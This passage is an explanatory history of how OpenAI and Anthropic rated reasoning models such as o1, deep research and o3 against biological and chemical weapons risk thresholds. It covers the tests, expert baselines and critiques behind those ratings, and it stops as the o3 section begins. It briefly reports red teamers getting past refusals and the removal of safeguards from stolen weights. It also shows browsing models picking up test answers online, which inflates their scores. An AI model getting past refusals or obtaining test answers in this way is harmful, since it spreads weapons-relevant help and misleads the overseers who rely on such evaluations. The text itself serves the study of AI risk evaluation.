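# Reasoning models and developers' biological and chemical risk thresholds, 2024 to 2026

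## The risk thresholds and the tests behind them

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable large language models have published policies on how they check new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Reasoning models scored higher than their predecessors on tests of weapons assistance. In the year after o1-preview's release, OpenAI and Anthropic raised their risk ratings or put stricter protections around their products.

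Both companies report such decisions in system cards, which they publish with a model to describe its safety tests and the reasons for releasing it. The ratings in these cards, such as Medium, High and ASL-3, come from separate policies and concern different people, so they don't form a single scale.

### Reasoning training

Developers trained the chatbots of 2023 in two main stages. They first had the model predict text from books, web pages and scientific papers, which gave it nearly all its factual knowledge, and then adjusted it to answer helpfully and refuse some requests. Reasoning training adds a stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results. The model attempts a problem many times, writing out its working, and a checker marks the final answers. The training then makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of working that led to correct answers. OpenAI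 (2024) wrote in the *OpenAI o1 System Card* that, over many rounds, the models learn to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

The method is easiest to apply where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. OpenAI did not publish the problems it used for o1. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it trained a similar model, R1, which relied heavily on mathematics and coding exercises with checkable answers.

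This seemed to have little to do with biology. A computer can run code in seconds, but it cannot check whether a cell culture would have grown. The extra stage also adds few new facts about pathogens, and OpenAI had filtered some sensitive weapons-related material out of o1's earlier training data. Many people who worried about biological weapons thought that lack of information was a smaller obstacle than lack of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain by doing laboratory work and seldom write down.

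Reasoning training makes models better at working through a problem in steps and going back when an intermediate result makes no sense. Finding out why an experiment failed takes much the same skill, and several of the biology tests consist of this kind of troubleshooting.

### OpenAI's levels

OpenAI set out its first risk scale in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023. The scale had four levels of risk in each of four areas, one of which was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

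| Level | What the model can do | Why OpenAI drew the line there |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Give information about as useful as textbooks and search engines | Little changes, since those resources already exist |
| Medium | Give existing experts "meaningfully improved assistance" in creating a known threat | Learning gets faster, but the users already have the expertise and a reputation to lose |
| High | Let an expert develop a novel threat, or let anyone with basic training in a relevant field create a threat | Many more people could do it, and novel threats may meet weak defences or none |
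| Critical | Let an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, let anyone at all create a known one, or complete the whole process through connected equipment without a human | Deaths could run into the millions |

OpenAI gave an introductory undergraduate biology course as its example of "basic training". The company rated each model twice, before and after adding safety measures. It could release a model only if the second rating was Medium or lower, and continue developing it only if that rating was High or lower. o1's move from Low to Medium therefore didn't restrict its release or further development. OpenAI also called its thresholds speculative and expected to revise them.

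The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, kept only the High and Critical thresholds because the two lower levels "were not operationally involved" in the work. A model now reaches High in the biological and chemical category if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A model reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it can run the full engineering or synthesis cycle through connected tools without human intervention.

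Three of the changes affect how to read later ratings. The new High threshold has no clause about experts and novel threats, so it concerns only novices. "Counterfactual" now means compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, so the spread of capable chatbots since then does not raise the baseline for judging a new model. A High rating now describes what a model can do and no longer blocks its release. OpenAI may release such a model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which the policy defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

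OpenAI has since kept the novice threshold but no longer gives the expert one its own tier. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and European law, has three CBRN tiers. The second repeats the wording of High, and the third repeats that of Critical. Help that "lowers barriers to experts", roughly the old Medium, is now in the bottom tier, along with help that a search engine could provide.

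### Anthropic's threshold and safety levels

Anthropic separates what a model can do from how well the company protects it, whereas OpenAI's first scale combined the two. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a capability threshold determines when the company must strengthen its protections, and an AI Safety Level (ASL) is the set of protections that then applies. Strictly speaking, "an ASL-3 model" is therefore a model behind ASL-3 protections.

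CBRN-3 is the threshold that matters for most of this history. A model reaches it when it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate degrees in science or engineering, create or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. The next threshold, CBRN-4, covers substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

ASL-2, the baseline, includes training the model to refuse harmful requests, enforcing a usage policy, detecting misuse automatically, and having security good enough to stop most opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 is stricter. It requires safeguards that withstand persistent attempts at misuse and a high level of protection against non-state attackers who try to steal the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and a thief who had them could run it without any safeguards.

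Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July 2026, replaces CBRN-3 with a threshold for "non-novel chemical/biological weapons production". The new threshold covers the same kind of user but drops radiological and nuclear weapons and counts only weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". A model meets a second threshold, for novel weapons, if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the work would otherwise require. Anthropic still uses ASL names for the protections on its existing models, but it no longer defines future levels by fixed lists of controls, which it found too rigid.

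Under these definitions, the "crossings" of 2024 and 2025 were different events. OpenAI's Medium rating for o1 meant that the model could help trained specialists plan faster. The ASL-3 protections that Anthropic activated in May 2025 were a response to concern about science graduates with no weapons expertise, and OpenAI's later High ratings reflected the same concern. The two companies' novice thresholds also differ slightly. OpenAI's covers helping a novice create a threat, while Anthropic's CBRN-3 also covers obtaining and deploying one. An engineer with no biology background would count as a novice under Anthropic's definition but perhaps not under OpenAI's, which requires a relevant background.

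None of the definitions contains a number, such as how many novices the model must enable or how often they must succeed. They use "meaningful" and "significantly" instead, which leaves both questions to the judgement of the company applying the rule.

### Ruling out and ruling in

A developer therefore has to use a test score to judge whether a model has reached a threshold that isn't defined as a number. Developers usually do this by setting two cutoff scores on the test in advance.

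Suppose a test asks a model to find the faults in failed experiments. The developer reasons that a model scoring below 50% would mislead its users too often for them to succeed, so it concludes from a score of 45% that the model hasn't reached the risk threshold. It also decides that a model scoring above 80% is as good as having a specialist at hand, so it treats a model scoring 85% as having reached the threshold. A score of 70% falls between these cutoffs, so the developer can't call the model either safe or dangerous on this evidence.

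What happens at 70% depends on where the policy puts the burden of proof. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. If it could not, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". A model could therefore come under ASL-3 without anyone having found that it helps novices. OpenAI's 2025 framework had no such automatic rule. It set "indicative thresholds" on its automated tests, and an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, weighed the results with other evidence before advising the company's leadership. By 2026, however, OpenAI acknowledged that in practice it had also treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

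Failing a test is stronger evidence that a model is below a risk threshold than passing is that the model has reached it. Most tests measure one skill that a weapons project would need. A model that lacks the skill cannot supply it, but even if the model has it, the project could still fail for other reasons. OpenAI likewise says that some of its own evaluations can help to rule a threshold out, but that a pass does not establish that the model has reached it. Such tests therefore stop being useful once models pass them.

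### Helpful-only models

A low score is reassuring only if the testers got the model to do its best, and refusals can prevent that. A released model declines many questions about dangerous biology, and a refusal earns no marks, so a low score may reflect refusals more than a lack of knowledge. In one comparison of model answers with experts' answers, OpenAI left out the overall results for the safety-trained versions of o1 because they consistently refused some stages of the questions.

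Developers test a helpful-only model, a version of the same system without refusal training, because safeguards can fail. (The o1 card's "pre-mitigation" model is the same idea under an older name.) A user may talk the model out of its refusals, or someone may steal the weights and remove the refusals by further training. A helpful-only score measures what the model could provide in those cases. It does not measure what an ordinary customer can get, so a product can be well guarded even if its helpful-only score is high.

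Tests can underestimate a model's abilities even when it doesn't refuse to answer, because better prompts, more time to think or better software tools can all raise its score. New techniques for raising scores also keep appearing after release. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

### Five kinds of test

Question sets with expert baselines are the cheapest and most common kind of test. Some are multiple-choice, and others ask for written answers, which the developer often has another model mark against a rubric. A model's score means little until specialists have taken the same test. For one set of 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) used a baseline from 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. Their median score was 42%, and their consensus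 score was 54%. A model that scored 50% would therefore beat the typical expert but not the experts as a group, and a developer could truthfully report either result. Another set, made with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, tests tacit knowledge. Its questions were meant to be obscure to anyone who had not tried the procedure or did not know people in the field. It is unclear whether written questions can capture that kind of knowledge.

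In expert red teaming, specialists question the model at length and judge how far its answers would help someone who intends harm. They can follow up, change their approach and notice errors that grading with a rubric would miss. For o1, OpenAI had six biologists talk with the model over a week while they worked on long questions about biological threats. However, experts have to guess what a novice would make of the answers, and an expert who spots a mistake at once can't easily tell whether a beginner would have followed it.

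Agentic tasks test whether the model can carry out work as well as answer questions. The testers give it a web browser or other software and ask it to complete a job that a laboratory assistant might do at a computer, such as retrieving a record from a scientific database or placing an order. These tasks are as relevant to the Critical level, where the model does the work itself, as they are to whether it can help a novice. Failures are hard to interpret because a model that can work out the right steps may still have trouble using the software.

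A human uplift trial comes closer to the wording of the thresholds. Uplift is how much better people do with the model than with other resources. The organisers randomly assign volunteers to do the same task with either the internet alone or the internet and the model, then compare the results. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports such trials on acquiring biological weapons, along with red teaming, virology tasks and several question sets. In most uplift trials, participants write a plan and experts grade it, so the result is uplift in planning.

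Laboratory trials avoid that limitation by having participants do real bench work on harmless materials, with or without a model to consult, and measuring whether the procedure works. They need laboratory space and supervision and take weeks or months, so they are a poor fit for companies that release a new model every few months.

OpenAI's second framework requires the cheaper, automated tests, which it calls "scalable evaluations", for every model it covers. If the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence, "deep dives" follow, which include red teaming and laboratory studies. The routine evidence behind a rating therefore comes from the tests that least resemble a novice working in a laboratory.

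### The thin chemical evidence

OpenAI's category is called "Biological and Chemical", and Anthropic's 2025 threshold named all four CBRN weapon types, but the testing was much narrower. OpenAI said in a footnote to its 2025 framework that it would prioritise biological evaluations and use them as indicators for the whole category, because biological threats could do more harm. All four tests in the biological and chemical section of OpenAI's o3 system card are about biology. The earlier o1 card was slightly broader. In one of its ten listed tests, experts probed the model on novel chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI also ran some chemistry question sets without reporting the scores.

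Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own in 2025. The contents list of its *Claude Opus 4.1 System Card Addendum* (August 2025) has only biological results under the CBRN heading. With ASL-3, Anthropic also introduced classifiers, separate models that screen conversations and block dangerous content. These covered only biological weapons at first, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

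Government testers filled part of the gap. The UK's AI Security Institute had early access to o3 for both chemical and biological evaluations, though the card gives no chemical results. There is a fair case for testing biology first, because pathogens, unlike chemical agents, can spread from person to person. But that difference in severity is not evidence that a model's chemistry capabilities keep pace with its biology capabilities, and a High rating provides very little information about chemical weapons in particular.

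### What developers believed before o1

The best evidence available before reasoning models suggested that AI helped people only slightly with creating biological threats. In January 2024 OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, an uplift trial of GPT-4, its leading model at the time. The participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group used only the internet, and the other half also used GPT-4, on tasks that covered the stages of creating a biological threat. The experts with GPT-4 had a version that did not refuse requests. Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score, out of ten, by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students.

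OpenAI called this a mild uplift, but it was not statistically significant. With about 25 people in each arm, the trial could have detected only a large effect, so the result was consistent with both no help and help of some practical value. Experts, the group the Medium level covers, seemed to gain more than students, whose gain was close to zero.

OpenAI rated the successor model, GPT-4o, Low for biological threats in its August 2024 system card. This meant that GPT-4o offered a would-be attacker roughly the same help as textbooks and search engines. OpenAI released o1-preview the following month.

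## September to December 2024: o1 moves the rating from Low to Medium

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and a smaller, faster model, o1-mini, and rated both Medium for CBRN risk. Five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) had rated GPT-4o Low. The full version of o1 followed on 5 December and kept the Medium rating.

OpenAI said in September, and again in almost the same words in December, that it rated the models Medium because they could help experts with "the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat". It considered the risk limited because such experts already know a great deal, but thought the ability might be an early sign of what later models could do. It rated the models below High because they did not enable non-experts to create a biological threat, which "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace".

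A model's overall rating was that of its highest-rated category. GPT-4o was already Medium overall because of its persuasive writing, so the new CBRN rating put no extra limit on release. The Safety Advisory Group gave the o1 models the same ratings with their safety measures as without them, "to err on the side of caution". If it had rated the models High without those measures and applied the same caution, OpenAI's policy would have barred their release.

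OpenAI increased its monitoring for CBRN misuse and adopted deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about the company's safety policies before it answers. But these protections were far from complete. When red teamers used automated methods in September to rework requests that the models had refused, o1-preview resisted only 44% of the time and o1-mini 15%, so what the models could do without refusals mattered in practice.

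### Answers that experts preferred to other experts' answers

The clearest evidence for the Medium rating came from a test in which experts with PhDs compared two answers to a long question about creating a biological threat, one from a model and one from a human expert. They judged which was more accurate, which was easier to understand and which would be easier to carry out in a laboratory.

OpenAI drew each human answer at random from the three highest-scoring answers that experts with internet access had written for its GPT-4o tests, and formatted the answers so that style would not sway the judges. A model with a win rate of 50% was therefore doing as well as some of the best experts in that group.

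OpenAI collected 5,575 comparisons from 44 judges for the September card. By December it had 46 judges and had added o1 to the evaluation. The table shows how often the judges preferred each model's answer to the expert's. The models tested were versions without refusal training.

| Model | Accuracy | Understanding | Ease of execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.5% | 61.2% | 54.1% |
| o1-mini | 67.4% | 50.6% | 79.6% |
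| o1-preview | 72.4% | 69.5% | 74.3% |
| o1 | 75% | 69% | 80% |

The reasoning models did much better than GPT-4o on accuracy. But GPT-4o already matched the experts on accuracy and beat them on clarity, and OpenAI described it as competitive with the expert baseline on all three measures. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's Low rating.

The two can be reconciled if the benefit of an answer depends on who reads it. An expert gains little from an answer no better than one an expert could write, so GPT-4o could match the baseline and still fall short of Medium, which concerned help to experts. A beginner might gain a lot from the same answer. The comparison therefore supports a Medium rating for o1 fairly well, but it gives little reason to think that novices would gain less than experts.

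The judges also rated "ease of execution" only from reading the procedures, which nobody carried out. A procedure can look easy because it leaves out the difficult part. An answer can also be easy to follow and wrong. o1-mini did almost as well as o1 on ease of execution but trailed it on accuracy.

OpenAI also graded the models' answers to these long questions against detailed rubrics. The questions covered five stages of creating a threat. The o1 models did well on the four practical stages, often much better than GPT-4o, but poorly on the first stage, coming up with an idea. The helpful-only version of o1-preview did the grading, so the scores for its own answers and those of closely related models may well be too high. OpenAI adjusted the grading after feedback from a biosecurity expert and checked that the model's grades agreed with the expert's, but it did not publish the level of agreement.

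All six biologists who spent a week with o1 found it significantly more useful than the internet alone and said it sped up their searches. Two said it was significantly helpful for information they would not have found online. The experts who had tried o1-preview in September gave similar reports and liked its help in adapting protocols to new conditions. They also found that it often invented citations and struggled with the details of very long protocols, and some preferred the internet for narrow questions.

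These survey answers came from people who knew they were using the model, and there was no comparison group. They show that experts felt the model made them faster and better informed, but not that their plans were more likely to work. Still, helping people who already have the skills plan faster is close to what OpenAI meant by Medium.

### Troubleshooting and tacit knowledge

OpenAI's other claim, that the models could not make up for a lack of laboratory skill, depended more on its question sets. The next table gives the results OpenAI published for o1 in December. The company tested a near-final version of the model. *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, by the blogger thezvi, criticised that version as weaker than the one customers received.

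| Question set | o1's result | Gain over GPT-4o | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting: 350 multiple-choice questions | 59% | 18 points | No score given |
| ProtocolQA: 108 faulty laboratory protocols, written answers | Below the median expert | 8 points | Median 42%, consensus 57% |
| BioLP-Bench: similar protocol questions, short answers | 33–34% | At least 13 points | Average 38.4% |
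| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting: multiple choice | Above the median expert, below the consensus | Small | Median 57%, consensus 80% |
| Tacit knowledge from specialists' own careers: 50 written answers | No exact score in the text | At least 11 points | No score given |

o1 beat GPT-4o on every set, but how it compared with the human experts varied a great deal, and the format of the questions seems to be a large part of the reason.

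Each ProtocolQA question describes a published protocol with a serious error added, gives the result of following it, and asks how to fix the procedure. In September, OpenAI used the original multiple-choice version. GPT-4o scored 57.4%, a near-final o1-preview 73.1% and the final o1-preview 81%. FutureHouse, the research organisation that wrote the questions, had found that human experts with internet access scored about 79%. OpenAI's system card did not mention that figure, so readers could not tell from it that o1-preview had roughly matched the experts.

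For December, OpenAI removed the answer options and recruited 19 scientists to take the harder version. It reported their consensus score as 57% in the o1 card and 54% in later ones. Every model now scored below the median scientist. OpenAI (2025) reported 23% for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, and described this as similar to the scores of o1 and o1-preview. On the same 108 faulty protocols, o1-preview had thus scored 81% with answer options and roughly a quarter of that without them.

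The scoring also changed, which makes the drop look larger. In September, OpenAI scored the model's most common answer from 32 attempts, but in December it scored single attempts. Even so, the December version is the better guide to whether a model could help someone at a laboratory bench, who has no list of repairs to choose from. Picking the right repair from a list is much easier than thinking of it.

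The multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge cannot have contributed much to the change in rating, since a model rated Low did as well on it as models rated Medium. OpenAI wrote in September that o1-preview without refusals was "non-trivially outperforming" GPT-4o, but the scores were 69.1% for o1-preview and 66.7% for GPT-4o. The near-final version of o1-preview with safety training also scored 66.7%. GPT-4o had scored 69% in its own system card, where OpenAI took the most common of ten answers. By January, OpenAI acknowledged that all the models it had tested performed about the same.

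The expert scores that OpenAI added in December raise a further problem for its argument. If the median expert scored 57%, GPT-4o had already beaten the typical specialist on questions meant to require hands-on experience or contacts in the field. The models may have picked up a good deal of tacit knowledge from text, in which case they had some of what novices lack. Or the questions may not measure tacit knowledge, because a model can use published information to work out the answers or eliminate the wrong ones. In that case, the test cannot show that the models lack it.

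The virology questions came from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and asked about experiments that had gone wrong. o1 scored 59%, but in December there was no human score for comparison, so readers could not tell whether that was good. In January, OpenAI reported that every model on its chart for this test, including o1, had scored above SecureBio's average for humans. Of the question sets, this one dealt most directly with work on viruses, and o1 scored higher on it than any other model OpenAI had tested.

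### Novel weapons and radiological threats

Under the 2023 policy, a model could also be rated High if it let an expert develop a novel threat. To test this, OpenAI brought in biosecurity and chemistry experts from Signature Science, which does national security work in the life sciences. The experts devised scenarios in which a helpful-only o1 might assist with new chemical or biological weapons, and rated its performance directly against OpenAI's risk levels.

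The experts rated 22 of the 34 scenarios Medium, 12 Low, and none High or Critical. They found that o1 was good at drawing together published work on modifying and creating novel threats, but that it did not significantly help people design threats that were both new and feasible, compared with the resources they already had.

This is better evidence against a High rating than the question sets are, because the experts judged what the threshold describes rather than a related skill. But it applies only to experts and novel weapons. OpenAI also published neither the scenarios nor a breakdown by subject, so the result doesn't show how well o1 handled chemistry.

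In a similar exercise on radiological and nuclear weapons, nine specialists held 42 conversations with a helpful-only o1. They initially rated four High, but further expert reviews lowered those ratings, leaving 32 Low and 10 Medium. The released o1 refused all the prompts that had drawn Medium or High ratings, and OpenAI rated it Low in this area. The company had no access to classified information, so it could not assess some of the steps. The Medium rating for CBRN as a whole therefore came from biological and chemical risks.

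### Erratic results on computer tasks

OpenAI also gave the models three agentic tasks: using a protein-structure program, finding a record in a public database and placing an order with a supplier. It tried several software set-ups, including a web browser tool built by the testing company Ranger.

The results followed no clear pattern. o1 found the database record 83% of the time without Ranger's browser and 17% of the time with it, and never completed either of the other tasks. The released version of o1-preview always found the record without the browser but never with it, while the version without refusals never found it without the browser. o1-mini and GPT-4 Turbo, an older model with no reasoning training, always placed the order when they had the browser, but o1 never did.

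These scores probably reflect how well each model happened to work with each piece of software more than its knowledge of biology, since removing a model's refusals does not make it worse at looking up a record. The scores are also in doubt because OpenAI described them as success rates over ten runs, and ten runs cannot produce a rate of 83% or 17%.

OpenAI concluded that the models could not yet automate biological work of this kind. This fit the test results, but they were weak evidence of what the models could have done with better tools. METR, a research nonprofit, tested an earlier version of o1 on a range of general computer tasks and estimated that around 70% of the failures it saw were likely spurious, for example because the model used its tools incorrectly.

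### Did the tests show that novices gain no help?

OpenAI's statement about non-experts is an inability claim, an argument that a model is safe to release because it cannot perform a dangerous task. Soon after the September release, critics objected that the published results did not establish this inability. A test can rule out meaningful help to novices only if it is clearly easier than coaching a beginner through laboratory work and the model clearly fails it. None of the three multiple-choice tests of laboratory skill in the o1-preview card met both conditions.

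ProtocolQA was probably easier than real coaching, but o1-preview matched the experts on it. The tacit knowledge test may also have been easier, but a score of 69% with no expert score for comparison was not a clear failure. The expert scores that appeared in December made it look more like a success.

The remaining test was Cloning Scenarios, a set of 33 difficult questions about planning multi-step work with DNA. On this test, o1-preview scored 39.4%, the same as GPT-4o and below the human experts' score of about 60%. But FutureHouse wrote the questions to test whether a model could assist professional biologists in research, and the experts had specialised software that OpenAI did not give the model. A model that fails questions this hard might still give a beginner useful help. The December card does not include this test.

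The critics also pointed out that the models took these tests alone. A person using a model can break a problem into parts, report what went wrong and ask again. OpenAI had studied this kind of use with GPT-4o by randomly assigning experts and novices to answer questions about biological threats with either the internet or the model. On one reading of its published chart, novices scored between 20% and 30% with the internet and between 50% and 70% with GPT-4o. These were written answers, not laboratory work, but they suggest that novices can do much better with a model than without one. OpenAI reported no trial with novices for o1-preview or o1. Only experts used those models in its biological tests, although the disputed claim was about non-experts.

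OpenAI answered that its models cannot replace laboratory skills. This argument has some merit. A model that produces text cannot handle equipment, and it has only the information the user thinks to report. Better planning would also not make up for a lack of tacit knowledge.

But OpenAI's threshold was whether a model's assistance would enable someone with basic training to create a threat, not whether the model could replace these skills. People usually learn laboratory skills from supervisors, colleagues and written instructions, along with a lot of practice. A model could provide some of that teaching without replacing the practice. The September tests did not measure how much it could provide, which was the relevant question. OpenAI said it was developing laboratory evaluations with Los Alamos National Laboratory, but it released o1-preview without reporting any results from them.

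Some of the other findings support OpenAI's position. If o1 scored near o3-mini's 23% on the written version of ProtocolQA, it found the right repair about half as often as a typical scientist. A beginner who relied on o1 would often get bad advice and might not recognise it. The September red teamers found that o1-preview's more detailed answers could make it more convincing than GPT-4o, which might lead people to trust claims it made up. Scientists who tried o1-preview on ordinary chemistry and other natural science tasks found that it left out hazard warnings and suggested unsuitable containment.

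o1 could still be useful over several weeks of laboratory work despite its low scores on single attempts. The median scientist also failed more than half of the ProtocolQA questions, but such scientists still run successful experiments because they can try again. o1 did better on the other December tests, scoring close to the expert average on BioLP-Bench and, as OpenAI reported the following month, above the human average in virology.

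OpenAI had reasonable evidence that the models helped experts to plan. Its claim that they did not help novices enough to count as High rested mostly on a general view of how hard laboratory work is, which it could have held without testing the models. The critics were right that OpenAI had not shown this claim to be true, but they did not show that o1 could guide a novice through the work, and no test from 2024 showed that either.

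### Government tests of o1

The American and British AI Safety Institutes, set up by their governments to test advanced models, both examined a version of o1 before its release. Their joint report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) includes biology results only from the American institute, which used five parts of LAB-Bench, the FutureHouse test collection that includes ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios. o1 scored below human experts on four parts and about the same as experts on the fifth, which covers data in tables.

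One of the four was the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, on which OpenAI had found o1-preview level with the experts. The two results may differ because of the scoring. When the American institute took o1's most common answer from 20 attempts at Cloning Scenarios, o1 rose from below the experts to about their level. The experts had each answered once, so whether a model matches them can depend on how many attempts it gets.

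With tools for handling biological sequences, o1 also improved greatly on questions about DNA and proteins and approached expert performance. The institute rewrote 200 of those questions to remove the multiple-choice options. Scores generally fell, as they had in OpenAI's tests, although many of o1's wrong answers missed the correct number by only one.

US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* described o1's biology results as generally comparable to those of the best reference models. The reference models included o1-preview, GPT-4o, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning training. OpenAI had mostly compared o1 with its own earlier models, so its system card could show a clear gain over GPT-4o without showing that o1 was ahead of other companies' models. The tested version of o1 had trouble using tools, and the institutes warned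 that a version with better tool use might do better on many of the tests.

The American institute was more cautious than OpenAI about what the results meant. It said it remained "uncertain" how o1's abilities would translate into real-world risk without better question sets and data from laboratory studies. It recommended studies in which people carry out practical biological tasks with a model's help, which the critics of the September card had also found missing.

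### o3-mini

OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January 2025 and also rated it Medium. Its explanation was the same as for o1, except that it now said the models could not "yet" replace laboratory skills. Without refusals, o3-mini beat o1 in the comparison with experts' answers and reached the expert average on BioLP-Bench. It scored 53% on the virology questions, lower than o1, and 68% on the tacit knowledge test, about the same as earlier models. OpenAI also noted that its long written questions were approaching saturation, because models without refusals already answered them so well that scores would soon no longer separate better models from worse ones.

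## February to June 2025: deep research and o3 stay just below High

OpenAI released deep research on 2 February 2025, two days after o3-mini. *Introducing deep research* (OpenAI, 2025) describes it as an agent, a system that works through a task on its own. It spends tens of minutes searching the web, reading what it finds and writing a report with citations to answer a user's question. It ran on an early version of o3, the successor to the reasoning model o1, and OpenAI had adapted that version for web browsing.

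OpenAI rated deep research Medium for chemical and biological risk, the same as o1, but warned that its models were close to High. It repeated the warning in April, when it released o3 and judged it below High.

### Deep research's training and release

OpenAI trained deep research by reinforcement learning on tasks that required searching, clicking through pages, interpreting files and combining many sources. Some tasks had answers that a computer could check. Others were open-ended, and a second reasoning model graded the responses against a rubric, according to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025). This extended reasoning training beyond mathematics and programming to work closer to reading up on a scientific problem.

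OpenAI published its system card for deep research on 25 February, about three weeks after Pro subscribers got access. The blog post *We're in Deep Research* objected that launching a product built on the full o3 without a system card went against the spirit of the safety commitments that AI companies had made to governments. It also quoted the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who regretted that OpenAI had not published even a brief discussion of red teaming. OpenAI said in the card that it had tested deep research for safety before the launch and had done further testing for some risks before offering the product to more users. Testing was therefore incomplete when Pro subscribers got access, and outsiders could not check the results.

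### Close to High, with small gains over o1

OpenAI gave the same reason for the Medium rating as it had for o1, but added a warning that several biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". It expected them to cross that threshold "in the near future".

The table shows deep research's results on five question sets when it could browse the web. One of them, WMDP, is a public collection of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge.

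| Question set | Published online? | Score with browsing | Gain from browsing | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | No | 62% without refusal training, 55% as released | Not given | Average 40% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | No | 72% | 4 points | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | Yes | 28% | 1 point | Median 42%, consensus 54% |
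| BioLP-Bench | Yes | Above the expert score | 2 points | 38.4% |
| WMDP, biology questions | Yes | 90% | 3 points | Not given |

These scores do not explain the warning very well. Deep research's best virology score was only three points above o1's, and its WMDP score was four points above. Without browsing, it scored 68% on tacit knowledge, about the same as GPT-4o in 2024. On ProtocolQA, it remained far below the typical scientist.

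The long written questions about creating a biological threat showed a clearer change. o1 had done poorly on the first of the five stages, coming up with an idea. A version of deep research without refusal training scored above 20% on all five, even without browsing. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) puts the human expert score on these questions at roughly 20%. The released version of deep research refused the practical stages and scored zero on them.

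Specialists from Signature Science, who had tested o1 on designing novel threats, did the same with deep research. They found that it was better than o1 at connecting separate sources and applying them in new ways. But none of their 31 scenarios reached High or Critical, because the model still could not give answers that were both new and technically feasible.

A different group of experts looked at the test results, spent a limited time with the model and concluded that it would not fully enable the average novice to create a biological threat. Their conclusion is the card's most direct evidence on the High threshold, but it is an opinion. It also does not rule out that the model could give a novice meaningful help without fully enabling them, or that an unusually capable or persistent novice might get further than the average one.

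OpenAI didn't say which tests had led to its warning, or what score would have changed the rating to High.

### How browsing contaminates a test

A test is contaminated when its answers have leaked to the model, so that the score overstates the model's skill. Developers had mainly dealt with this by keeping test questions out of the training data. That is not enough for a model that can browse, because it can look up answers during the test. An answer key, a published solution or a hint in a forum discussion might then contaminate the result if it is anywhere on the public internet.

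OpenAI measured the effect most carefully in cybersecurity, using hacking puzzles in which the model has to find a secret string hidden in a vulnerable system. Deep research solved 56.8% of the college-level puzzles with browsing and one attempt at each. After OpenAI removed attempts in which the model had found hints or solutions online, that score fell to 39%, and the score on professional-level puzzles fell from 29.6% to 17.7%. The corrected scores were within the margin of error of the scores without browsing, so most of the apparent benefit of browsing had come from contamination.

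The biology tests were less exposed to contamination. The virology and tacit knowledge questions had not been published, so a model could find useful background online but no answers, and OpenAI treated the gains from browsing on these tests as real. It acknowledged that the other three sets in the table could be contaminated but thought the effect was small, since browsing raised those scores by only one to three points.

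That inference was fair for deep research but did not hold for o3 on ProtocolQA. ProtocolQA adds its errors to published protocols, so a model that finds the original can spot the change by comparing the two versions, without seeing an answer key. In April, OpenAI reported that a version of o3 with browsing and no refusal training scored 43% on this test. This was one point above the median scientist's 42%, and no other version of o3 or o4-mini did as well. In July, OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent lowered the score "as a result of further decontamination efforts". The corrected score was below the scientists' median, as were the scores of all the other models in the comparison.

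OpenAI's later tests had stricter controls. Wallace and colleagues blocked sites such as protocols.io, where scientists share laboratory methods. For GPT-5, OpenAI also used a classifier to flag attempts that looked like cheating, and people reviewed every attempt it flagged.

Cheating is harder to define when the question is how much a model helps a novice. Someone whose experiment has failed might well find the fault by comparing their steps with the original protocol, and a model that did this for them would be useful. Blocking the protocol sites removes this help from the score. However, OpenAI's 2025 framework compares the model with the tools available in 2021, which included search engines, so a novice could have found many of the same protocols without AI. The corrected score therefore better measures the model's own troubleshooting, but it may understate what a novice could achieve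 with a model that browses.

### o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI released o3 and a smaller reasoning model, o4-mini, on 16 April 2025. Both could search the web, run code and analyse images while reasoning, so browsing was no longer limited to a specialised product. (The copy of the system card in OpenAI's online archive is wrongly dated 1 March 2024.)

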